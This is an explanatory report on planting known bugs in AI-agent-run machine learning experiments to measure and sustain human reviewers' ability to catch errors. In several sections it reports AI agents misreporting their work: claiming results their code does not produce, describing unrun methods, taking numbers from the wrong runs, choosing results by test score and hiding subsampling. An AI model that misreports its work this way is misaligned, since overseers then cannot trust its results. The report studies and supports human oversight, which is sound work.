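# Designing Bug-Planting Drills for Human Review of AI-Run Machine Learning Experiments

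## What a bug-planting drill is

In a bug-planting drill, an organisation puts known flaws into work that people are about to review, and records how the reviewers respond. This report covers drills for machine learning experiments run largely by AI agents, which are systems that plan their own steps and use tools such as a code editor. The agent writes the code, starts the training runs, collects the numbers and drafts the conclusions. A human reviewer then decides whether anyone should rely on the result. We call the flaws added for the drill planted bugs, and any consequential flaw that nobody planted a real error. Drills are useful because when a reviewer misses a real error, usually nobody finds out, so a team can go for years without knowing whether its reviewers catch most errors or hardly any.

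No AI laboratory appears to have published a trial of such a drill. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper on human oversight, comes closest to proposing one. Among many other measures, it suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether the overseer catches them, and giving overseers who miss one a break, a change of task or retraining. The paper does not test the idea. Most of the evidence comes from neighbouring fields, and some of it applies to AI-run experiments better than the rest.

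### What the reviewer receives and decides

In an invented example, a team wants to know whether removing duplicate documents from the training data makes a small language model better at answering factual questions. An AI agent runs the experiment and returns a package containing its framing of the question, the code and configuration files, the logs of each training run, a table of results, and a write-up reporting a three-point gain.

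The reviewer can approve the package, send it back with objections or reject it. They judge only whether the evidence in the package supports the conclusion well enough for the team's next step, such as publishing it, changing the training data of a larger model, or building a second experiment on top of the first. The write-up is the quickest part to read but the least informative, because it can describe a wrong number as clearly as a right one. To find the flaw, the reviewer often has to check the code or the logs.

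Little has been documented about how people do this with AI-run experiments. The closest study covers ordinary software. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the authors' own company, about how they oversee coding agents. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned with it, watched it run and reviewed its work afterwards. They found agent-written code hard to review and took shortcuts, such as treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. That shortcut is probably worse in machine learning, where code can pass every test and still compare two models unfairly.

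### One planted bug from start to finish

Suppose the package on duplicate documents is ready for review. A colleague who runs the drill and will not review this experiment makes a copy and changes one line in it. The model trained on the cleaned data now gets more training steps than the model it is compared with, so the gain may come from longer training alone. The colleague reruns whatever the change affects and updates the write-up so that code, logs and numbers all agree. Before the package goes out, the colleague enters the bug in the registry, the restricted record of every planted bug. The entry gives the line, the effect on the result, the location of every copy, and what a reviewer must report for the bug to count as found.

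The reviewer opens the package in the ordinary queue. They find the bug if they report the unequal training and miss it if they approve the package. If they object to something sound instead, that is a false alarm, and the bug remains unfound. If they report a real error that nobody knew about, that is worth more to the team than finding the planted bug, but it doesn't count toward the drill's score. The scorer uses the description written in the registry beforehand to decide which of these happened. Without it, they would be tempted to count any vague unease about the training setup as a success.

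The colleague then tells the reviewer that the experiment contained a planted bug and where it was (the reveal). To remove the bug, the team replaces the altered package with the original, deletes or labels the copies, and checks the registry before anyone publishes the work or acts on it (the release gate). The original still needs a proper review because it may contain a real error, and a reviewer who spotted the unequal training in the first ten minutes may have stopped looking at that point.

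### Measuring detection and sustaining it

A drill can serve to measure how well reviewers detect flaws, or to keep them detecting flaws. These are different aims with different histories.

The older aim is to sustain detection. In the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines, and despite long training and strong motivation, they missed more blips as their watch went on. The chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*, from a National Academies book on crews who must go suddenly from waiting to action, recounts how the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. On his simulated display, accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. By the 1960s, psychologists were adding artificial signals to watchkeeping and inspection tasks to give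 the person on duty something to find, and detection improved in many of the laboratory studies.

*The Watching* (Gawron, 2019), a review of vigilance research for the research organisation MITRE, lists false signals among the remedies that applied research supports, but compares them to crying wolf because they can give the operator a wrong picture of the system's state. It also cites a radar simulation in which irrelevant signals made people much slower to detect the real ones. Later experiments weakened the original rationale, that bored observers need stimulation. They found watchkeeping demanding and frustrating, which limits how much extra work anyone should add to it.

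The use of planted errors for measurement came from software engineering. In fault seeding, usually credited to Harlan Mills of IBM in the early 1970s, someone plants known faults in a program before testers examine it. The share of planted faults the testers find estimates the share of native faults they find. Airport security has used software that projects images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags, both to measure screeners' performance and to keep them alert, as the radar psychologists had wanted to do with their watchers.

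For an AI laboratory, the two aims call for different designs. Measuring how well reviewers detect bugs requires planted bugs that closely resemble real errors and don't change reviewers' habits, whereas a drill meant to sustain careful review should change those habits. If the drill does make reviewers more careful, its detection rate doesn't show how well the same people would do without a drill.

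Mitchell and colleagues have both aims in mind. They treat a missed planted error as direct evidence that an overseer's judgement has declined. Their wider worry is that the more a system does by itself, the less practised its human operator is when something goes wrong, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. They also acknowledge drawbacks. Monitoring of this kind is workplace surveillance, and a manager can use the data for performance evaluation. It is also subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people aim at it. A reviewer who gets good at recognising planted bugs in particular will score higher without catching more real errors.

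### Hits, misses and rare errors

A detection rate alone doesn't describe a reviewer well, because someone who objects to every experiment finds every flaw. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for people picking out faint signals from noise, addresses this by also counting how often the reviewer objects to sound experiments. The made-up figures below are for a reviewer who checks 100 experiments, 20 of which have a flaw.

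| | Reviewer reports a flaw | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed (20) | 14 hits | 6 misses |
| Sound (80) | 8 false alarms | 72 correct rejections |

The reviewer's hit rate is 70% and their false alarm rate is 10%. These rates depend on the reviewer's sensitivity and criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the reviewer tells flawed work from sound work, regardless of how readily they object. It is calculated as d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a distance in standard deviations on the normal curve. Here d′ is 0.52 + 1.28, or about 1.8. The criterion is how much evidence the reviewer wants before reporting a flaw. If this reviewer wanted more evidence but could still tell flawed from sound work equally well, their hit rate could drop to 50% and their false alarm rate to about 3.5%. They would then miss ten flaws instead of six, although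 d′ would still be about 1.8.

Where should the criterion lie? Gawron gives the standard answer, a threshold on the likelihood ratio, meaning how much more probable the evidence is if there is a flaw than if there is none:

optimum = (P(sound) ÷ P(flawed)) × (value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

With equal stakes on both sides, the last fraction is 1 and only the frequencies matter. The optimal threshold is 4 when 20% of experiments have a flaw and 99 when 1% do. An ideal reviewer with a d′ of 1.8 would find about 55% of the flaws at a threshold of 4 and about 5% at 99. To return to a threshold of 4 when 1% are flawed, the reviewer would have to care roughly 25 times as much about flawed experiments as about sound ones. People may not shift as far as an ideal reviewer, but a reviewer who lets a larger share of flaws through as they become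 rarer may be responding sensibly to what they see.

The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. Prevalence here means the share of experiments with any flaw, planted or real. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, accuracy in watchkeeping experiments rises with the frequency of signals, and the decline during a watch often comes from a stricter criterion (requiring more evidence before reporting a signal) rather than lower sensitivity (being less able to tell signals from noise). Losses of sensitivity seem to occur in very demanding tasks with faint signals, a fast pace or a heavy load on memory. Gawron cites work that attributes the decline to lost sensitivity, so the question remains open. The distinction matters for drills because more frequent flaws should mainly change the reviewer's criterion. A reviewer who does not understand the training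 code needs something else, perhaps instruction or more time.

According to one theory in Gawron's review, observers estimate how common signals are partly from how often they report one. Missing a signal therefore lowers their estimate, which makes them require stronger evidence before reporting another, so they miss more. Reviewers of AI-run experiments are highly vulnerable to this loop because an experiment whose error they missed looks sound to them. Revealing a planted bug after a reviewer misses it interrupts the loop by showing them the miss.

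It is less clear whether the benefit would outlast the drill. The National Academies chapter cites several studies in which people who had trained on frequent signals later did better than those who had trained on rare ones, even when signals were rare in the test. Gawron reports that newly trained operators, who are used to a high rate of signals, show a steeper decline in performance once on watch, and that training with fewer signals reduced the decline. These findings could both be true if people trained on frequent signals start out performing better but decline faster.

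These findings come from people watching displays for brief signals. Reviewers work at their own pace and can reread a log, so they probably don't show much of the half-hour decline seen with Mackworth's display. The effect of rarity is more likely to carry over, because it depends more on expectation than on tired eyes. But the theory assumes that an observer can weigh all the evidence on a single scale, which is doubtful for someone comparing code, logs and a results table.

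### How often people catch planted errors in AI output

The most direct evidence on people checking AI work comes from medicine. Biro and colleagues (2025) had 20 physicians review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. Medical Economics, a trade magazine for doctors, reported that each error was missed by at least 65% of the physicians, and that 35 to 45% sent the flawed drafts unedited. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI systems that check clinical notes, put the physicians' catch rate at about a quarter to a third, roughly the same for omissions as for outright errors.

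Four of the 18 drafts (22%) contained errors, so rarity cannot explain much of why the physicians missed most of them. The study is small, and four errors are too few to show which kinds of flaw people catch. There is also far less to check in a reply to a patient than in an experiment, and no code to run. The study took only a single measurement, so it does not show whether repeated drills would have made these physicians any better.

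People who spent about two hours on each machine learning codebase, with an AI's help, distinguished flawed versions from sound ones better than chance, but they found the flaw only about half the time.

### The running example

In a hypothetical laboratory, six reviewers each check 10 experiments a week for 50 weeks, which makes 3,000 reviews a year. When the experiments reach the reviewers, 20% contain real errors (the residual error rate), or 600 a year. The drill plants bugs in 5% of the experiments (the injection rate), or 150 a year. Each reviewer therefore gets 25 planted bugs a year, one every two weeks. Reviewers find 70% of the real errors and 70% of the planted bugs. That rate is generous compared with the physicians' results, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

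| Per year | Present | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs | 150 | 105 | 45 |
| Real errors | 600 | 420 | 180 |
| Real errors after AI checkers | 30 | 21 | 9 |

The team can count the 45 missed planted bugs because the registry lists them. The team has no such list for the 180 missed real errors, so the drill's value as a measurement depends on how well the 45 represent the 180. If the team plants bugs regardless of whether an experiment already has a real error, about 30 experiments will have both, and 24% of the experiments reviewers see will have at least one flaw.

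The last row shows a second case, in which AI checkers look for errors before the reviewer does and leave real errors in only 1% of experiments. Each reviewer then encounters about five real errors and 25 planted bugs a year. Those five may also be of a different kind from the errors the checkers removed. Fox and colleagues tested AI judges on clinical notes and found that they were good at spotting added or altered facts but close to chance at noticing missing ones. If checkers of experiments have a similar weakness, many of the remaining errors will be omissions.

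Keeping the detection rate at 70% in this second case is perhaps the least safe simplification in the example. Without the drill, a reviewer would see a flaw in one experiment out of a hundred, and the prevalence effect should be strongest when flaws are that rare. With the drill, about 6% of experiments contain a flaw, and the team planted nearly all of those flaws itself.

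## Choosing and building the bugs

In the running example, reviewers find planted bugs and real errors at the same rate, 70%. Whether that assumption holds depends largely on which bugs the team plants and how it builds them. Bugs that no AI agent would ever write can raise the score without measuring how well reviewers find real errors, and bugs that experts would argue over can lower it.

### What to plant

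The best guide to choosing bugs is the errors that AI research agents already make. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, ran eight combinations of model and agent software on 100 research tasks and sorted the failures in the 800 runs into 45 patterns. Many are not visible in the final report, because the agent claims a result its code does not produce or describes a method it never ran. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), a test of whether agents can rediscover published findings, lists omitted control conditions, missing data normalisation and experiments on very few samples as agent errors.

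A realistic false number is usually a real number taken from the wrong experiment, metric or run. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 agent-written submissions and found that about four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but came from the wrong one of these sources.

The table below lists the kinds of bug most worth planting. The coding error in the last row comes from *BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, 2026), a Google project in which an AI agent plants bugs in working machine learning code. The other examples are invented.

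| Bug | Example | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | The fine-tuning data contain questions from the test set. | Data preparation code, dataset files |
| Unfair tuning | The new method gets 40 trials to find a good learning rate, and the baseline gets its default. | Configuration files, list of runs |
| Confounded comparison | The model trained on cleaned data also gets more training steps. | Configuration files, training logs |
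| Wrong metric | The claim is about factual accuracy, but the score measures word overlap with a reference answer. | Evaluation code |
| Selective reporting | The agent ran ten random seeds, and the table averages the best three. | Logs of all runs |
| Claim the logs contradict | The write-up gives a validation score as the test score. | Results files |
| Omitted control | The agent credits a new prompt's wording for a gain, but never tried another prompt of the same length. | Nowhere, since the run is missing |
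| Undisclosed subsampling | The agent scored 200 of the 1,000 test questions and reports the result as the full test. | Evaluation code, logs |
| Silent coding error | The script puts the model in training mode only once, so after the first validation pass it trains in evaluation mode. | Training code |

How often each kind of bug occurs in real work is unknown, but data leakage, the textbook example, may be less common in agents' work than its fame suggests. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined two open-source systems that carry research from idea to paper and found no data leakage in either. However, both systems let test scores influence which result to report. One experiment reversed the test scores of five candidates, so that the worst in training and validation looked best on the test. One of the systems, The AI Scientist v2, then chose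 that candidate in 49% of trials, having never chosen it before the swap. Some runs also used a subset of the data, or data the system had made up, and the papers did not always disclose this. Alfaqeeh and colleagues likewise found that the checks for test-set leakage and hard-coded values almost never flagged a problem, whereas the checks comparing the paper with the work often did.

A drill made up mostly of leaks could therefore give reviewers practice at catching an uncommon error. A team can base its mix of bugs on the errors it has already found in its own agents' work, but that record leaves out the errors its reviewers tend to miss. For this reason, omitted controls deserve a larger share of the drill than they have in that record. To plant one, the builder deletes the control run, its logs, its row in the results table and every mention of it in the text.

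### How Tampered ML plants a flaw

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed recipe for planting methodological flaws, which it uses to test whether AI models can tell which of two proposed experiments is sounder. The experiments are short descriptions with no code or logs, so the recipe covers how to design a bug but not how to implement it.

1. *Choosing papers.* The pipeline starts from highly rated papers at three large machine learning conferences, and an AI model keeps those with at least two clearly specified experiments.
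2. *Extracting facts.* A model lists the facts of one important experiment: its setup, conditions, data, procedure, tuning, metrics, controls and decision rule. It marks anything the paper leaves out as unspecified instead of guessing. Several independent AI checkers compare the list with the paper, and a majority must approve it.
3. *Writing the original proposal.* The model turns the list into prose. Checkers compare the prose with the list and confirm that a reader could follow it without the paper. A candidate that fails gets one repair.
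4. *Planning the flaw.* The model decides which part of the method to change and why the change would undermine the experiment, before it edits anything.
5. *Making the edit.* The model applies the plan to the proposal and changes as little as possible. The median proposal has about 1,050 words, and the median edit changes 2.0% of the text, or some 20 words. No edit reaches 10%.
6. *Passing the gates.* The changed detail must really differ from the paper, and not match some other variant of the experiment in it. It must change what a researcher would run. A reader must be able to detect the flaw from the proposal and its context. The text must contain no odd phrasing or other clue to which version is the altered one.
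7. *Filtering by difficulty.* The pipeline drops pairs that a panel of models got right whichever proposal came first. This leaves 1,858 pairs.

A drill can borrow most of this. Planning the flaw before editing produces the description that the registry needs. The flaw must also be detectable from the package, because reviewers can't fairly be blamed for missing something that left no evidence there. The difficulty filter is more doubtful. It suits a test of AI models, which would otherwise soon score close to 100%, but a drill that keeps only hard bugs will underestimate how many ordinary errors reviewers find.

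### Why hard bugs need an expert's check

Ebadian and colleagues had people with graduate training in machine learning check 210 pairs, one person per pair. Each validator first chose the sounder design without knowing which was the original, then saw the intended flaw and judged whether it was real and consequential. The validators accepted 166 pairs. The sample deliberately overrepresented difficult pairs. After correcting for this, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the benchmark is valid, with a 95% confidence interval of 81% to 91%. Validity was much lower among the pairs that the best models got wrong.

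| Top three models that chose correctly in both orders | Pairs reviewed | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 52 (66%) |
| One | 43 | 32 (74%) |
| Two | 47 | 44 (94%) |
| All three | 41 | 38 (93%) |

Validators usually rejected a pair because they thought the edit had changed the method without making the experiment clearly worse. One wrote, "I think both are valid choices, and probably both should be reported." They rejected other pairs because the edit was too trivial to matter or the excerpt lacked a detail they needed to judge it.

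The same thing happens with code. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, tested 12 AI models as reviewers of hardware designs and found that six of the 120 supposed bugs were harmless. The code worked correctly and failed its tests only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six made up half of the bugs the models had apparently missed. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a study of AI models auditing scientific code, 19 of 81 defects went undetected in all sixteen readings under one set of instructions. Two raters judged that the written specification did not settle whether 13 of those 19 were really defects.

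So when nobody finds a planted bug, there is a fair chance that it isn't a real bug. Invalid bugs lower the measured detection rate. If reviewers find 70% of valid bugs and rightly ignore the invalid ones, the measured rate is 60% when 86% of the planted bugs are valid, and 46% when 66% are valid, as among the hardest pairs.

An expert who will not review the experiment should therefore check each bug before it goes out, and the two stages that Ebadian and colleagues used are a good model. The expert first chooses between the original and flawed designs, then sees the flaw and judges whether it is valid. The second verdict should decide whether to keep the bug, even if the expert first preferred the flawed design. Validators who had preferred the original called the flaw valid 93% of the time and never invalid, but validators also accepted the flaw in 46 of the 73 pairs in which they had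 first preferred the flawed design. A drill needs flaws like these, which a trained person can miss and then agree are serious. Preferably two experts should give the verdict, because a single person's opinion is a weak test of whether a bug is disputable.

Measuring a code bug's effect can help show whether it matters. Wu and colleagues added each planted change to the clean code separately and ran it. Of 364 changes, 97 had no material effect on the test score. But an omitted control can leave a conclusion unsupported without changing any score, so the expert's judgement is still necessary.

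### A worked example: test questions in the training data

Suppose an agent has compared two ways of choosing data for fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a particular task. One copy of a small language model trains on 10,000 questions chosen from a large pool by a new scoring method. Another copy trains on 10,000 chosen at random from the same pool. The agent tests both on 5,000 other questions. The pool contains copies of some test questions, so the script filters them out before either selection. Both models answer about 60% correctly, and the agent concludes that the scoring method does not help.

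The builder moves the filter into the branch of the script that draws the random sample. The scoring method now picks from the unfiltered pool, and 500 test questions end up in its training data with their answers. If the model gets 95% of those right and 60% of the rest, its score is 0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 60 = 63.5%. The write-up reports a gain of 3.5 points and recommends the method for a larger model.

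The number of leaked questions and the size of the test both had to be chosen carefully in this example. With 1,500 leaked questions, the gain would be 10.5 points, and a reviewer might object to its size without looking for the cause. A gain of 3.5 points could easily be chance if the test had only 1,000 questions. A reviewer who pointed that out would be right, but the scorer would still have to record a missed bug.

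The evidence is in the script, which calls the filter in only one branch; in the log, which lists removed questions for only one model; and in the training file, which overlaps with the test file. The write-up still includes the claim that the agent removed test questions from the pool, a false statement an agent would naturally make after reorganising a script. Under the registry entry, a reviewer finds the bug by reporting either the overlap or the missing filter, and a comment that the gain looks too good doesn't count.

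### Editing the report, editing the logs or rerunning

The builder can plant such a bug in a package by changing the write-up alone, editing the code and logs by hand, or adding the bug to the code and rerunning the experiment.

| | Edit the report | Edit code and logs | Rerun with the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best suited to | Claims the logs contradict, some selective reporting | Bugs in experiments too expensive to repeat | Anything that affects training or evaluation |
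| Realism | High for reporting errors, low for others | Good until someone recomputes a number | High |
| Compute cost | None | Almost none | Up to the cost of the whole experiment |
| Telltale traces | A change in writing style, a report newer than its draft | Scores that do not match the saved outputs | Late file dates, comments that explain the bug |

It makes sense to plant a misplaced number by editing the report, because the real error has the same form. The builder can swap a score for one from another run in minutes. Editing the report doesn't work for the leak in the worked example, because changing a sentence about the filter would leave the code correct.

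To test whether an AI auditor could detect leakage, Luo and colleagues took projects by the two research systems, changed the code so that the training set included the test set, and altered the logs to match. For each of four pitfalls, they assembled 200 projects, half with the pitfall and half without. Given only each project's paper, the auditor classified 45.5% of the projects in the leakage set correctly, slightly worse than guessing. Given the logs and code as well, it classified 80.0% correctly. Across all four pitfalls, it classified 51.4% correctly with the paper alone and 74.0% with the logs and code added.

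A reviewer who reads only the write-up will probably do no better than chance on a leak either, so for this kind of bug a drill largely tests whether reviewers open the code. But the editing may explain part of the auditor's improvement. Luo and colleagues say they had to inject leakage and metric misuse by hand, and accuracy on these rose by 34.5 and 24.5 points with the extra files, compared with 15 and 16.5 on the other two pitfalls. Leakage and metric misuse may just be easier to see in code, or the edited projects may contain small inconsistencies that help a careful reader find the bug.

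Such inconsistencies are hard to avoid. If the builder of the leak edits the files without retraining the model, they have to invent the 3.5-point gain. The saved answers to the test questions still give a score of 60%, and the training curves belong to a run that never saw the leaked questions. A reviewer who recomputes the score will find results that appear fabricated. That is a serious flaw, but the builder introduced it by accident and it isn't in the registry.

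Rerunning avoids this problem because the code produces the numbers. In the worked example, only the model with leaked data needs retraining, which halves the cost. An injection rate of 5% adds at most about 5% to the laboratory's annual computing bill for experiments, if the altered experiments are of average size and the bugs work at the first attempt. Some bugs may need more attempts. Wu and colleagues required each set of planted changes to crash the program or worsen the score by more than three standard deviations of the normal variation between runs, and gave the AI agent up to five more tries when it failed. A drill needs a different requirement, since the most harmful errors often make a result look better. The rerun should finish normally but change the conclusion or remove the support for it. When training is too expensive to repeat, the builder can plant a bug in the evaluation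 or the analysis and rerun only that part.

### Making the bug look like an agent's mistake

Bugs that AI models insert on request tend to be recognisable. Many of those in *BuggyMLE* came with a comment justifying the change, which a person making an honest mistake has little reason to write. In *Tricky²*, Granger, Khati and colleagues (2026) planted bugs in programs that already contained human errors. They told their models to add exactly one bug, leave the existing ones alone and not touch comments or formatting. These rules make sense for a drill too. Leaving existing bugs alone matters because a builder who tidies the code may remove a real error before the reviewer can find it. However, Granger and colleagues checked only that the result was valid code, not whether anyone would have written it.

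Planted bugs may be more realistic if the model that writes them isn't directly asked for a bug. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) reports that a model told to insert a bug makes small local changes that have little connection to how bugs normally arise. Asking it to rewrite a piece of code lets errors appear by accident, and having it learn to reverse real fixes makes the bugs more realistic still. A laboratory can do something similar by hand if the builder takes a fix someone made to an agent's work and undoes the same kind of fix in a new experiment.

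Bugs with no such history can be too easy to spot. Mahmud tested AI reviewers on the same 42 hardware designs with real bugs, which were mistakes by code-writing models, and with artificial bugs, which changed a single operator. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 artificial ones (1.8%). A drill using the artificial bugs would have understated the miss rate for real ones by about two-thirds. People may respond differently from these models, but a swapped operator is probably easier for them to spot too.

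Before using its planted bugs, a team can test whether they look real by mixing them with real errors from past experiments and asking colleagues to tell the two apart. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), 11 experienced Python users tried this with bugs in ordinary software and were right 55% of the time. They called 65% of the real bugs real, but also 55% of the artificial ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of only about 0.26. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) also found no evidence that experts could reliably tell its planted bugs from natural ones. For machine learning code, a practitioner rated 30 of the bugs from Wu and colleagues and considered 27 plausible in real projects.

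More realistic bugs are also harder. All ten AI models that Wu and colleagues examined bug by bug were worst at fixing the most realistic ones. The models also struggled with silent bugs, which leave the validation score intact. One such bug shifted the labels by one place, and the validation score stayed at 0.953 while the test score fell to 0.017. If a team makes its bugs more realistic from one quarter to the next, reviewers' detection rate may fall even if they review as well as before, so comparisons over time need a stable mix of bugs.

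### How reviewers learn to spot the planting

The people in the sorting studies each saw a few dozen bugs, out of context, whereas reviewers in a drill see planted bugs for years and learn more about what they look like each time one is revealed. Airport security has tested screeners with planted threats for decades, and the planting is still imperfect.

In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 X-ray images in which software had planted weapons or bombs. At least 12 screeners rated each image. They judged that 24% of the images contained artefacts, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay at an odd angle to everything around it. They judged the scenario unrealistic in 26%, often because the threat was somewhere no attacker would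 hide it. In total, 34% had an artefact, an unrealistic scenario or both.

Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners may look for artefacts instead of threats, and that the hit rate probably overstates how well they would detect real threats. The study did not measure by how much, but arithmetic gives a limit. Screeners at this airport found 88% of the planted threats. If they found all the unrealistic images, their hit rate on the realistic ones was about 82%. In a drill with the same share of unrealistic bugs, a detection rate of 70% could mean a rate of only 55% on the realistic ones. The true rates on realistic items may be even lower, because the screeners could only report artefacts they were aware of.

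In a laboratory, a reviewer might recognize a planted bug by a file with a later date than the others, a gap in the numbering of runs, the builder's writing style, or the builder's preference for data leaks. Reviewers can pick up on these signs without trying to cheat. Their scores then go up, and they may start to treat the absence of such signs as reassurance. An experiment with a real error but no late file date would then get less attention than it did before the drill began.

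In the airport study, only 8% of images were unrealistic when the software put the threat inside a bag, compared with 65% when the threat was among loose items in a tray, because a full bag has more places where an object looks natural. Bugs may likewise look more natural in complicated experiments. Riz à Porta and colleagues still advise keeping some threats in trays so that screeners don't stop looking there, and a drill should keep some bugs in short, simple experiments for the same reason. They also suggest preparing complete images in advance so that someone can check their quality before use.

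Another remedy is to put the same traces in some sound packages. The builder can take sound experiments through the same process, making a harmless change to the code, rerunning it and writing up the results again, so that late file dates appear in both sound and flawed packages. Canary strings, the markers that help keep altered files out of training data, should also go in both, because they would reveal every planted bug if only flawed packages had them.

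### Before or after the AI checker

If a laboratory uses AI checkers, the builder also has to decide whether to plant bugs before or after the checkers run. In the running example, checkers remove 95% of the real errors. If they remove planted bugs at the same rate, and the team plants 150 a year before the checkers run, seven or eight will reach its six reviewers. Planting bugs at this stage measures the review process as a whole. With reviewers finding 70% of what reaches them, about 1.5% of planted bugs get past both the checkers and the reviewer. But so few bugs reach the reviewers that the results show almost nothing about any one of them, and to get 150 through, the team would have to plant one in every experiment it runs.

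If the bugs go in after the checkers have run, all 150 reach the reviewers, and the detection rate measures only the reviewers' performance. But most are kinds of bugs that the checkers would normally have removed. Reviewers could do well on leaks and unequal training, which they rarely see in practice, and badly on the omissions that do get past the checkers. The checker's report would also describe the package as it was before the bug was added. If the report confirms that the filter covered both training sets, the drill has given reviewers false information from a tool they have reason to trust.

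A better arrangement is to run the checker on each altered package privately, keep the bugs it misses, and send those to reviewers with the checker's actual report. The detection rate then applies to the errors reviewers are there to catch, and the private runs measure how often the checker finds planted bugs. When reviewers see the checker's warnings as they work, including the actual report also preserves any influence those warnings have on them.

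This arrangement takes a lot of work because, at a 95% removal rate, the builder needs about 20 candidates for every bug that survives, unless they concentrate on kinds the checker is known to miss. To save computing time, they can show the checker the altered code first, rerun only the experiments whose bugs it overlooks, and then run a second check on the finished package. An update to the checker can make the whole stock of bugs obsolete. The bugs an AI model fails to find are also the most likely to be disputable, so an expert should agree that each one is a flaw before a reviewer sees it.

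## How many bugs to plant relative to real errors

The running example uses residual error rates of 20% and, where AI checkers have already removed most errors, 1%. Planting bugs in 5% of experiments only slightly raises the share of experiments with flaws when the residual rate is 20%, but when it is 1%, most of the flaws a reviewer sees are planted. A laboratory therefore needs a rough idea of its residual error rate before deciding how many bugs to plant.

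### Error rates found so far

The largest count for AI-run research comes from *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark whose misplaced numbers Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced. Nine AI agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, and an AI judge compared the resulting 135 papers with their code and logs. The judge failed 114 (84%) on integrity, most often because the paper did not match the code (90 papers), its numbers contradicted the records (85), or it claimed work the agent had not done (68).

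A laboratory should not assume that 84% of its own experiments are flawed, because a paper fails this check if it fails any one of about 18 items. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, passed 97.8% of its items, but 4 of its 15 papers still failed. Some of the failures are also small. Alfaqeeh and colleagues mention a paper that reports 400 training epochs (passes through the data) when the logs show 320, and another that claims ten random seeds when the agent ran nine. These false statements may not change the papers' conclusions, and an error must be consequential to count as a real error. The failure rate also depends on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second AI judge regrade 30 of the papers, it passed 12, while the original judge had passed six. They did not establish which judge was closer to an expert's view.

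The rate also varies a lot between agents. Six of the nine agents, including Claude Opus 5, failed on every paper, whereas Opus 5's successor, Claude Opus 5.5, failed on 11 of 15. A laboratory that changes its agent can't assume that the previous agent's error rate still applies.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied only two projects, but in much more detail. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished machine learning paper, six days, and $3,000 to spend on running the model. They then read its logs and code, and the paper's original authors graded the result. They found no significant reward hacking, by which they mean hiding or misrepresenting experiments to support a more compelling conclusion. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agent, which was told to double-check their work, caught all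 five before the final draft. Those five errors would count towards an error rate measured before checking, but not towards the residual error rate.

An experiment can be flawed even when the agent reports it honestly. The original authors rejected both papers, and one author objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. A reviewer should send back a package with that conclusion.

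Published research by people also contains errors. *AI is writing more research code* (Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones, 2026), a World Bank blog post, cites an audit of 110 articles in leading economics and political science journals. The audit found substantive coding errors in 26 of them (24%), although 85% of the articles were computationally reproducible. At least nine of the flawed articles must have been reproducible, so rerunning the code is not enough to find such errors. But these articles had already passed peer review, and their fields use different data and methods from machine learning.

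Singh and colleagues also cite a test of AI agents on econometric tasks. When the agents could run and correct their code, 97% of their results were right, up from 79%. In every remaining failure, the code ran normally but returned wrong numbers. Checking can evidently remove most errors, but the ones that remain may be the hardest to notice.

### How a laboratory can estimate its own rate

A laboratory needs to know what share of its own experiments still have a consequential flaw when they reach the reviewer. To estimate this, the team can draw experiments at random from the review queue, before planting any bugs in them, and give them to two experts who have more time than a reviewer and can rerun the code. The experts need a written definition of a consequential flaw, such as "a flaw that would change the team's next step". Without one, they may count minor errors, such as a report that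 says ten seeds were run when there were only nine.

Suppose the experts audit 100 of the 3,000 experiments in the running example and find that 20 are flawed. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 13% to 29%. That is precise enough for choosing an injection rate, because reviewers see plenty of real errors anywhere in that range. If the experts find only one flawed experiment, the interval runs from almost zero to more than 5%, which makes the choice much less certain. The experts will also miss some errors, so the true rate is probably higher than their estimate.

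Errors found later, for example when another team tries to build on a result and fails, are a poor guide to the real error rate, because many others may never be noticed. The team should repeat the audit whenever it changes its agents or its AI checkers.

### What happens when flaws are rare

The main argument for planting more bugs than measurement requires is the prevalence effect, which is people's tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with untrained volunteers who searched cluttered images for tools. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that the volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, reports that false alarms fell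 at the same time. A stricter criterion for reporting a target would produce both changes, although Wolfe thinks it is not the whole explanation.

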